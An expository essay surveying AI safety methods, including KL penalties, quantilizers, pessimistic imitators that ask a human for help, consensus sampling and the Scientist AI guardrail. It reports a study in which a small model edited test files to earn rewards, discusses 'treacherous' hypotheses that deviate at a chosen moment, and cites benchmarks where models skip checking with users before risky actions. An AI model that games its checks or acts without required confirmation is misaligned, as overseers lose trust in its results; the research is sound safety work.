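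A 10-nat agent in a short conversation and a 20-nat agent in a long one both average about 0.04 nats per token, yet the second is silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the average per token. The difference is much larger for agents that work for hours. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens can reach a total divergence of about 4,000 nats, more than five times what it needs to switch to a plan that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe.

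### Further from people than from the model

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that its base does about once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real training conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If real teachers do this less often, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from real teachers. For example, if teachers did it in one conversation in a million, an agent that always did it would be 13.8 nats from them.

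The paper includes no count of silent teachers, so this argument rests on plausibility. It is also only approximate for the 10-nat agents, which were not silent all the time. I think it is convincing about teachers but less so about documents. Web text probably includes blank templates, chat logs with missing messages and badly copied transcripts. Documents in which "Teacher:" is followed by nothing could be more common than one in 22,000, and if so, Mixtral may be predicting its training documents quite well. That would not make it a better base, because the base was supposed to stand in for teachers.

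A quantilizer's result depends on whether it selects among complete conversations or single lines. Suppose Mixtral produces a silent conversation once in 22,000 tries. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks complete conversations would return a silent one at most 0.5% of the time, even if silence scored highest. An agent limited only by the matching KL budget of 4.6 nats could be silent in about half of its conversations. A quantilizer that selects each line separately loses most of its advantage over the KL-limited agent.

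### Repetition as a rival explanation

Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify one step of the theoretical argument, that plans which nearly maximize the reward are simple to describe. Silence is simple and probably maximizes this reward, but it would be just as simple if it scored badly. They also acknowledge that Mixtral and the training process were too weak to validate the theory directly. The harm was also mild, since the worst they say of the silent teacher is that it would probably seem condescending.

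The agent's design may partly explain the simplicity. A single layer that adjusts token scores can easily learn to favour line breaks, but an elaborate plan would be hard for it to learn.

Continued silence may also have been likely under the base model for a more ordinary reason, which is that text models tend to repeat patterns already in the text. This is an inference that Cohen and colleagues did not test. After several empty lines, such a model predicts another, whether or not it is uncertain about what kind of teacher it is imitating. The student was also Mixtral and nearly always chose its most probable token, so it could have fallen into the same repetition, whereas a real student would probably have asked whether the teacher was still there.

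Varying how unfamiliar the conversation is would help separate the two explanations. If the penalty for switching comes from the model's uncertainty about people, it should be smaller in situations unlike anything in the training text. If it comes from repetition, it should be about the same in every situation. Which explanation is right makes little practical difference for repetitive behaviour, because an optimizer can exploit either. It matters more for elaborate harms, since a habit of repetition doesn't reduce the penalty for a plan with many different steps.

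### Later experiments with KL penalties

Nobody appears to have repeated the teacher experiment, but a related one had a similar result. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and a file that tests the answers. The model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or editing the test file. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations from another AI model, 10% of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The cheating rate ended above 96% at all three penalty strengths they tried, including zero.

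The penalties were probably too weak to test a strict limit fairly. If the fine-tuned model cheated as often as its demonstrations, a model that always cheated would diverge from it by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per puzzle. The strongest penalty, 0.01 per nat, would then subtract only 0.023 from a reward of 1. The demonstrations also included cheating, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agent did something that teachers hardly ever do.

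Damani and colleagues had much more success with a second model, a discriminator trained to tell the agent's outputs from the demonstrations. The agent earned a reward only for outputs that passed the test, and earned more if they looked like demonstrations. This reduced cheating to 1%. In a story-writing task, the discriminator compared summaries of the stories, and the agent's stories were closer to human ones than those produced with any KL penalty.

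This resembles a suggestion from a forum reader of Cohen and colleagues, who compared the silent teacher to images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The reader proposed checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary of the teacher's behaviour would look very odd, even though each further empty line is easy to predict. But a discriminator can learn to penalize a behaviour only after the behaviour has appeared. In the puzzle task, cheating rose briefly around step 30 before the discriminator suppressed it. This delay is acceptable in an arithmetic puzzle, but not when a behaviour could cause a disaster the first time it occurs.

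The KL penalty can fail to prevent cheating because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, which keeps its total penalty small. Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty working token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. This is only partly right, because the expected per-token penalties add up to the KL divergence for the whole output.

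Common software may not control that total properly, though. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined how training programs implement the penalty. A popular method adds an estimate of each token's divergence directly to the training loss. The resulting updates ignore how one token changes the divergence of later tokens, so they do not optimize the intended objective. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, an implementation whose updates are correct on average produced better models, including on subjects outside the training tasks.

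A model can also fall silent when developers penalize wrong answers and allow it to abstain. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that a model can collapse into abstaining in a way that weakens the influence of both the reward and the KL penalty. A policy with a separate setting for every prompt does not collapse this way.

### What a penalty guarantees

A KL penalty does imply a cap like Taylor's if training finds the exact optimum and the reward is bounded. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the standard formula for the optimal agent π, where λ is the strength of the penalty, r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

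π(y) = base(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the base. A penalty of 0.2 per nat gives a cap of about 148, similar to a quantilizer with q just below 1%. A penalty of 0.05 gives a cap of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too loose to be useful.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the true reward grows as the penalty gets weaker. In their experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short.

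### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues state in their abstract that all cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base. This was a simplification even when they wrote it, since the reference model has usually had some assistant training, and by late 2026 it is out of date.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty because it slowed learning. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without it. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe for an agent that works in a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version. Developers of such agents now worry more about the model drifting away from the slightly older copy that generated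 its training samples. Limiting that drift keeps each update small, but many small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

The KL penalty is still used. Lambert mentions a current open-source training program that sets the penalty's strength to 0.05, the value that gives the cap of 485 million above. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that a KL penalty made training more stable and made offline tests better predictors of success in live use.

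Lambert says the change happened because rewards from automatic checks are much harder to exploit than rewards from a learned model of human preferences. The KL penalty can still matter a lot with learned rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. Automatic checks are safer only if the model can't tamper with them, as it could in Damani and colleagues' puzzles.

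Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning seems to favour solutions close to the starting model. Lambert cites a study which found that training on a model's own samples tends to find high-reward solutions to a new task that have a low KL divergence from the original model. This helps a model keep its earlier skills, but it offers little protection against a switch like the teacher's, which earned a high reward with a KL divergence of at most 20 nats.

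## A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

The twins and the silent teacher show how an agent can exploit the probability that an imitator gives to actions people never or hardly ever take. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed to remove that probability. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

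### How the imitator chooses

Like the Bayesian imitator, the pessimistic imitator has a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest weight and keeps a running total of the weights. A hypothesis belongs to the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the running total up to and including that hypothesis, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

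The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it. If the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the exchange opens on a Sunday for the first time, and the imitator has three hypotheses about the traders, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the third predicts a disastrous trade. With α = 0.2, the second hypothesis stays in the top set because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The third drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

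| | Buy | Hold | Disastrous trade | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis 1 (weight 0.6) | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 (weight 0.3) | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 3 (weight 0.1) | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
| Bayesian average | 57% | 33% | 10% | |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the disastrous trade has the highest proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer always makes that trade when it starts from the Bayesian average and never does when it starts from either pessimistic imitator.

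The imitator can avoid the disaster without dropping the third hypothesis. In the last row, where α = 0.05, the disastrous trade still gets zero because the other two hypotheses in the top set give it zero. But buying and holding also get zero, so the imitator can only ask for help. A larger α therefore makes the imitator more useful but risks dropping a true hypothesis.

### The cost of dropping the truth

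Suppose the third hypothesis is true, and it predicts that before trading on a Sunday, the traders sensibly phone the exchange to check that its systems are working. With α = 0.2, the imitator ignores this hypothesis and buys half the time, although none of the traders would.

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A hypothesis is in the top set as long as its weight stays above α, because the running total never exceeds 1. The true hypothesis's weight falls to α only if the average of all the hypotheses gives the demonstrator's choices w/α times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. Since the demonstrator follows the true hypothesis, a standard argument shows that the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w.

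If the weights in the example are prior weights, w is 0.1. The theorem then gives no guarantee for α = 0.2, but for α = 0.001 it guarantees that the true hypothesis stays in the top set with a probability of at least 99%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. Designers have to estimate w, though, since they would not need an imitator if they already knew the true hypothesis. If the prior halves the weight for each extra bit, a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits requires an α of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷.

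### What the theorems promise about questions and disasters

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe but useless, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often theirs asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³

The probability of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million. More caution also raises the limit on this sum, because an α ten times smaller makes the limit a thousand times larger.

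Another theorem, about bad events, assumes that the true hypothesis stays in the top set and that neither the demonstrator nor the environment reacts to who chose an action. Over any fixed period, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is then unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator's probability may still be much higher than the demonstrator's, because the bound on it shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity under the demonstrator.

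The imitator can make an event more likely than the demonstrator would, because asking for help gives the demonstrator another chance to choose the action. Suppose hypothesis 1 in the table is true, so traders hold 30% of the time. With α = 0.2, the imitator holds 30% of the time without asking. It asks another 20% of the time, and the trader holds in 30% of those cases, which adds 6%. The total is 36%, or 1.2 times the human rate. In general, one step can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1 + θ, and these factors multiply over a long history, but an action that people never take still has zero probability.

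### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator passes three fussy clients' wishes to a team that finds restaurants. Each request has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits once some other set of probabilities fits the requests more than 100 times better than the right one. A client who always wants a star therefore quits after one request for a restaurant without a star.

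In 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The imitator makes decisions only when clients want a restaurant, which is three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of its decisions. At step 1,000 of one run, the hypotheses in the top set assigned one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%. The true probability was 22%, but the imitator used the lowest estimate, 11%.

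The theorems' bounds are far too loose to predict this result. With equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in 32,768 steps. The bound on bad events is below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability under about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorems show that the imitator eventually learns under very general conditions, and the simulation shows that it can learn quickly in an easy case where the hypotheses are certain to include the truth.

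### Why the guarantees come back

The safety of an optimizer built on this imitator doesn't depend on those loose bounds. Let μ be the people's distribution and ν the pessimistic imitator's. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the minimum over that set can't be higher than the true probability, so ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a.

Cohen and colleagues use this fact in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Raising the base's probabilities from ν to μ can only lower an agent's KL divergence from the base, so for any agent π,

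KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ KL(π ‖ ν)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of people. The Bayesian imitator gave no such assurance.

Cohen and colleagues don't apply the result to quantilizers, but Taylor's bound follows from the same inequality. The derivation here is an inference from the two results. A quantilizer built on ν takes each action with probability Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q, so for any hidden cost c,

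Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ν(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ μ(a)·c(a)

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the people's own behaviour, as in Taylor's original argument. The bound can fail only if the true hypothesis drops out of the top set, which happens with probability at most α/w.

For this to work, the quantilizer must not rescale the probabilities of the imitator's actions to add up to 1. If the imitator would ask for help 90% of the time, its actions have a total probability of 0.1. A quantilizer that rescaled them and kept the top 1% would make those actions 1,000 times as likely as under the imitator, instead of 100 times. Best-of-N makes this mistake if it ignores the requests for help and keeps drawing until it has N actions.

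Without rescaling, a 0.01-quantilizer needs only 0.01 of the imitator's probability to fill its selection, so it can act every time unless the imitator would ask for help more than 99% of the time. But if the imitator asks for help with 4% of its decisions, as in the travel agency, the probability of completing a plan without asking falls below 1% after about 113 decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer that selects among plans of that length or longer therefore has to ask for help some of the time.

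The imitator also has to exclude the optimizer's actions when it updates its weights. Otherwise, those actions could raise the twins' weight until the true hypothesis dropped out of the top set. The update rule in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* counts only actions that the demonstrator chose, so it meets this requirement.

### How often it would have to ask

The imitator may ask for help very often in new situations. Careful people have responses ready for situations that have never come up in the data, such as stopping at a flooded road. A hypothesis that includes this response is longer than one that leaves it out, and no data favour it until the first flood. If the response takes 30 bits to describe, the true hypothesis has only about a billionth of the shorter one's weight, and α must be even lower than that to keep it in the top set. But then every twin that needs 30 extra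 bits or fewer also stays in the set, so at the first flood the hypotheses disagree completely and the imitator asks for help.

A careful newcomer would do the same, and one answer rules out every twin that predicted something else for that flood. However, simple new events are probably common, given the earlier argument about twins, so the imitator might keep asking questions for a long time.

Paul Christiano raised a related objection when Cohen presented the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. On each of 999 decisions, a different bad hypothesis makes a prediction that differs from all the others. On the remaining decision, all 999 bad hypotheses predict the same disastrous action, and only the true one predicts something else. The imitator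 can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask about all of them. The number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, which is astronomically large for a realistic model of a person.

Cohen agreed and said the paper's bound is worse than that, but found the example very unrealistic. Most hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth predict people poorly and soon make errors. If each observation rules out half of them, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining hypotheses are "treacherous" ones, which predict people well but deviate at a chosen moment. The important quantity is then the ratio of their weight to the truth's.

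Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this ratio. Christiano argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to specify, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen expected the intended model to be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Cohen also pointed out that treacherous hypotheses might all deviate at the same important moment, in which case a single question would expose many of them.

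Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched an algorithm in the same discussion that asks fewer questions. It assumes that there are two actions and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. It also assumes a known minimum δ for the weight of the truth and a known maximum ε for the total weight of treacherous hypotheses. The algorithm acts if all remaining hypotheses predict the same action, or if those predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, since treacherous hypotheses can't account for a lead that large. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.01%, this is a little over 100, compared with about 10,000 if questions grow with 1/δ. Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for such demonstrators, but the algorithm still becomes useless if ε/δ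 is around 2¹⁰⁰.

### People, computation and the missing truth

Asking for help only works if someone is available to answer. A driver can't wait for advice at full speed, and Christiano worried that many cautious systems might stop at the same moment. Cohen and colleagues call the continuing need for human oversight a potentially significant drawback. In an extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and no agent can stay within a finite KL divergence of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the optimizer refuse to act and giving interrupted plans a utility of zero, which would encourage the optimizer to choose plans it can finish.

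The guarantee also assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think the imitator would plausibly keep a bad event unlikely if the event is unlikely under the best available approximation of the person, but they have not proved it. The minimum is quite sensitive to such errors. If every hypothesis assigns 1% probability to an action that people never take, the pessimistic imitator does too.

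The ideal imitator also takes far too much computation, because it compares an enormous number of programs at every step. Cohen and colleagues know of no state-of-the-art language model trained this way, and they consider approximating the method an open problem.

### Using several models instead of every hypothesis

The most obvious approximation is to train several imitators and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a system by Menda and colleagues (2019) that handed control to the demonstrator if its imitators disagreed enough, or if its own action was too far from the demonstrator's. This made the imitator more robust, but the experiment took place in an environment that restarts after a failure.

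An ensemble of a few networks can easily leave out the hypothesis that matters. If the driving records contain no floods, five networks trained on them may all predict that the driver keeps going when the road is flooded, and because they agree, the system doesn't ask for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of plausible hypothesis.

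*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a guarantee for a small number of models by assuming some of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability each model gives that output. If designers believe s of the models are safe, the algorithm accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. For any kind of harm, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability of such an output across the safest s models.

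With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm gives each output the minimum probability, like the pessimistic imitator. A larger s lets it produce outputs to which a few outlying models give little or no probability. If we treat the three hypotheses about the traders as three equal models and set s = 2, a single attempt buys with a probability of 25%, holds with a probability of 15% and never makes the disastrous trade. Four attempts produce an answer 87% of the time, whereas the strict minimum over all three models would never produce one.

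In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three image generators, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Choosing a generator at random gives an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave no answer to 37% of the 30 prompts when allowed one attempt at each, and answered all of them when allowed four. It never returned an image with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary generators were also the same model, so they agreed perfectly about ordinary images.

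Real language models may agree much less, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a crucial limitation. Suppose a pessimistic imitator gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of its models assigns, and these minimums add up to 90%, leaving a 10% chance at each step that it asks for help. It would then complete a 100-token answer without asking about once in 38,000 tries. Short or tightly specified answers and yes-or-no decisions avoid much of this problem.

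*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a follow-up method that always gives an answer. After a failed attempt, it records the probability of acceptance. It can also identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the decision. But Kalai and colleagues prove that if a single attempt succeeds with probability Z, no method that always answers can guarantee less than 1/Z times the risk of the safest models. If Z is one in a thousand, any such guarantee must allow at least 1,000 times that risk, so asking for help is much safer when a person is available.

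### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

An agent could also ask for help whenever its situation is too different from earlier ones, even if all its models agree. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent in a setting where some mistakes are permanent. In its example of why the agent needs help, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without prior knowledge, the agent can't tell which is which, and it can't safely try them to find out.

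Their agent picks an action and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor (the demonstrator) chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. The method assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of similarity has to treat the two spots as very different.

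Under this assumption and some standard technical ones, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of possible situations. The new guarantee is weak when many features describe a situation. With n features, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one feature and about 530,000 for ten. Text and images have many more features, so the method would need a much more compact measure of similarity.

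Current language models are unreliable at deciding when to ask the user. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether models check with the user before risky actions such as deleting a file. Every model chose to ask less often when acting with tools than when only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Presenting the same decision in a different but equivalent way changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. A model's answer about whether it would ask first is therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

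*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measured whether agents ask for information they need to complete programming and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task. 40% of its questions were useful (precision), and it asked for 49% of the information it needed (recall). GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.5 questions per programming task and one per database task. Asking more questions would not necessarily help, because a model can ask often and still not ask for the information it needs.

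### Pessimism about the score

The proxy utility can be pessimistic too. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea for agents that learn from a fixed record of actions and rewards. The agent scores each action by its estimated reward minus a margin for uncertainty. An action that averaged 0.9 over two tries might have a margin of 0.6, so the agent would rank it below one that averaged 0.8 over a thousand tries with a margin of 0.03.

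With N records from near-experts, the agent's shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/N rather than the usual 1/√N. In the simplest setting, choosing the most common action does even better if the best action makes up more than half of the record. Copying the demonstrators can therefore work better than using the rewards when the demonstrators are good enough.

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to best-of-N for language models. Its researchers trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward before choosing the winner. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method there and on two harder sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small Llama model with N = 512:

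| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N and then fell. The penalty prevented most of this decline. In one case, a long, wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. On the two harder sets, the reward model had become so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best.

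This method is much easier to use than a pessimistic imitator because it takes little extra computation and doesn't need anyone to answer questions. The researchers consider it less conservative than methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the base, since it penalizes only the answers that are unusual for the reward model.

But it doesn't protect against harm that looks ordinary. A clinic plan that skips allergy questions may resemble thousands of other plans, so the penalty is small and the plan keeps its high score. Best-of-512 can still make such a plan up to 512 times as likely as under the base. A pessimistic imitator would limit the rate of such plans to 512 times the rate at which careful people write them. This limit holds provided that best-of-N counts each request for help as one of its N draws and, when all N draws are requests, asks a person.

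## A predictor that treats documents as records of who said what

A pessimistic imitator still learns from what people do, and a text model still learns to continue documents whether or not they are true. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build a different kind of predictor, which takes a statement in plain language, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this predictor as the core of a system called Scientist AI.

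The predictor doesn't choose actions, so by itself it isn't a base for a quantilizer. But a developer could use it to estimate what a careful person would do, or how much harm an action sampled from another model would cause.

### From claims to records

Suppose a clinic writes on its blog that skipping allergy questions harmed nobody. An ordinary text model learns to write sentences like that. In Scientist AI, a step called contextualization first turns the sentence into a record: "On 3 March 2025, the clinic wrote on its blog that skipping allergy questions harmed nobody." The record is true even if the claim is false. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the data.

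Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and it includes the source, venue and date. They use a separate format, called factual syntax, for direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Hypotheses about the world also use factual syntax, so that a user can ask whether something is true and not just whether someone said it. They record anything that isn't clearly a measurement, an output or a proof as a communication act.

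Most of the data then show only what people said. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record, so that the predictor also learns about truth. When the record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether that claim is true.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 10% probability that skipping the questions is harmless. A clinic would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because clinics like to look good. The blog post therefore raises the probability only to 14%. Hospital data then show a rise in allergic reactions, which has a 5% chance if skipping is harmless and a 50% chance otherwise. This lowers the probability to 1.6%.

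A thousand copies of the post would change little, since people might copy it whether or not it is true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make this point in *The Scientist AI* with the example of a web flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model becomes more likely to repeat the claim, while the new predictor mainly learns more about the people who make it.

Contextualization also changes how the predictor treats fiction and rare authors. It treats a novelist's plan for hacking a booking system as something a novelist wrote, so the plan is no longer a candidate for the model's answer alongside an administrator's plan. But the predictor still contains the information needed to imitate the novelist. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could recover an ordinary text model by asking, for each possible next token, how likely the document is to continue with it.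 They count this as an advantage because the design gives up no predictive ability. But if a developer sampled text this way, the output could again imitate any of the rare authors.

### Training without feedback from consequences

A forecaster who can influence an outcome can be accurate by making the forecast come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor can do the same whenever people act on its output, for instance if its forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

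Bengio and colleagues therefore require that nothing in training depend on the effects of deployed predictions. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward the predictor for outcomes or choose between versions of it based on their results after deployment. If they observe the effects of a prediction, they may only add them to the dataset as ordinary records for a later training run.

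The predictor still has to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, as in Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion. Suppose that releasing a forecast that a bank run has probability q makes the true probability 10% + q/2. Then only a forecast of 20% remains correct after its release. If several forecasts would remain correct, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses one by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such "what if" questions accurately is an open problem.

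The 2026 paper also states the requirement formally. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line at random, and the predictor's forecasts influence the point's steps. If left and right are symmetric, a predictor with the same symmetry can't pull the point towards +5 from every side, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still pull the point towards 0. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour.

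### The guardrail

A predictor trained only for accuracy would answer questions about toxins as readily as questions about rain. The software around it therefore checks each answer before releasing it. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the software releases the answer and if it releases nothing. The software withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | no release) ≥ α

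Here logit p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

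For rare harms, this threshold resembles the factor 1/q in Taylor's bound, since a difference of 4.6 means that harm is about 100 times as likely. But the threshold compares the chance of harm with the chance if nothing were said, rather than with the chance if careful people were acting. The ratio is also only the predictor's estimate, whereas a quantilizer's cap holds by construction.

As with quantilizers, small increases in risk can compound. Fifty answers that each raise the odds of harm by 10% could together raise them 117-fold. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole series as a separate assumption, which developers must check for each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false if a nurse asked how to treat an overdose.

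### The main safety bound

The central theorem addresses the worry that training might accidentally produce a predictor that keeps its own guardrail from detecting serious harms. A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system built on it would raise the log-odds of H, calculated with the exact posterior, by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers.

Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network is randomly initialized, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within any band. At every step of training,

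P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C · R, so the average over bands can't exceed that. The theorem is useful only if R is tiny and C isn't too large.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

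I think the example makes R look much smaller than it may be, because one mistake can cause all 10,000 errors. A predictor that wrongly treats agreeing with a user's delusions as harmless would approve most of the dangerous replies. If 1% of predictors in a band had that flaw, R could be close to 1%. The paper accepts that a systematic misreading of this kind would be dangerous, but argues that it would be rare and that nothing in training would favour it.

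That last claim is the argument for a modest C. Training receives no signal about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate correct. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers would learn little by sampling them about the low-loss bands where a trained predictor ends up.

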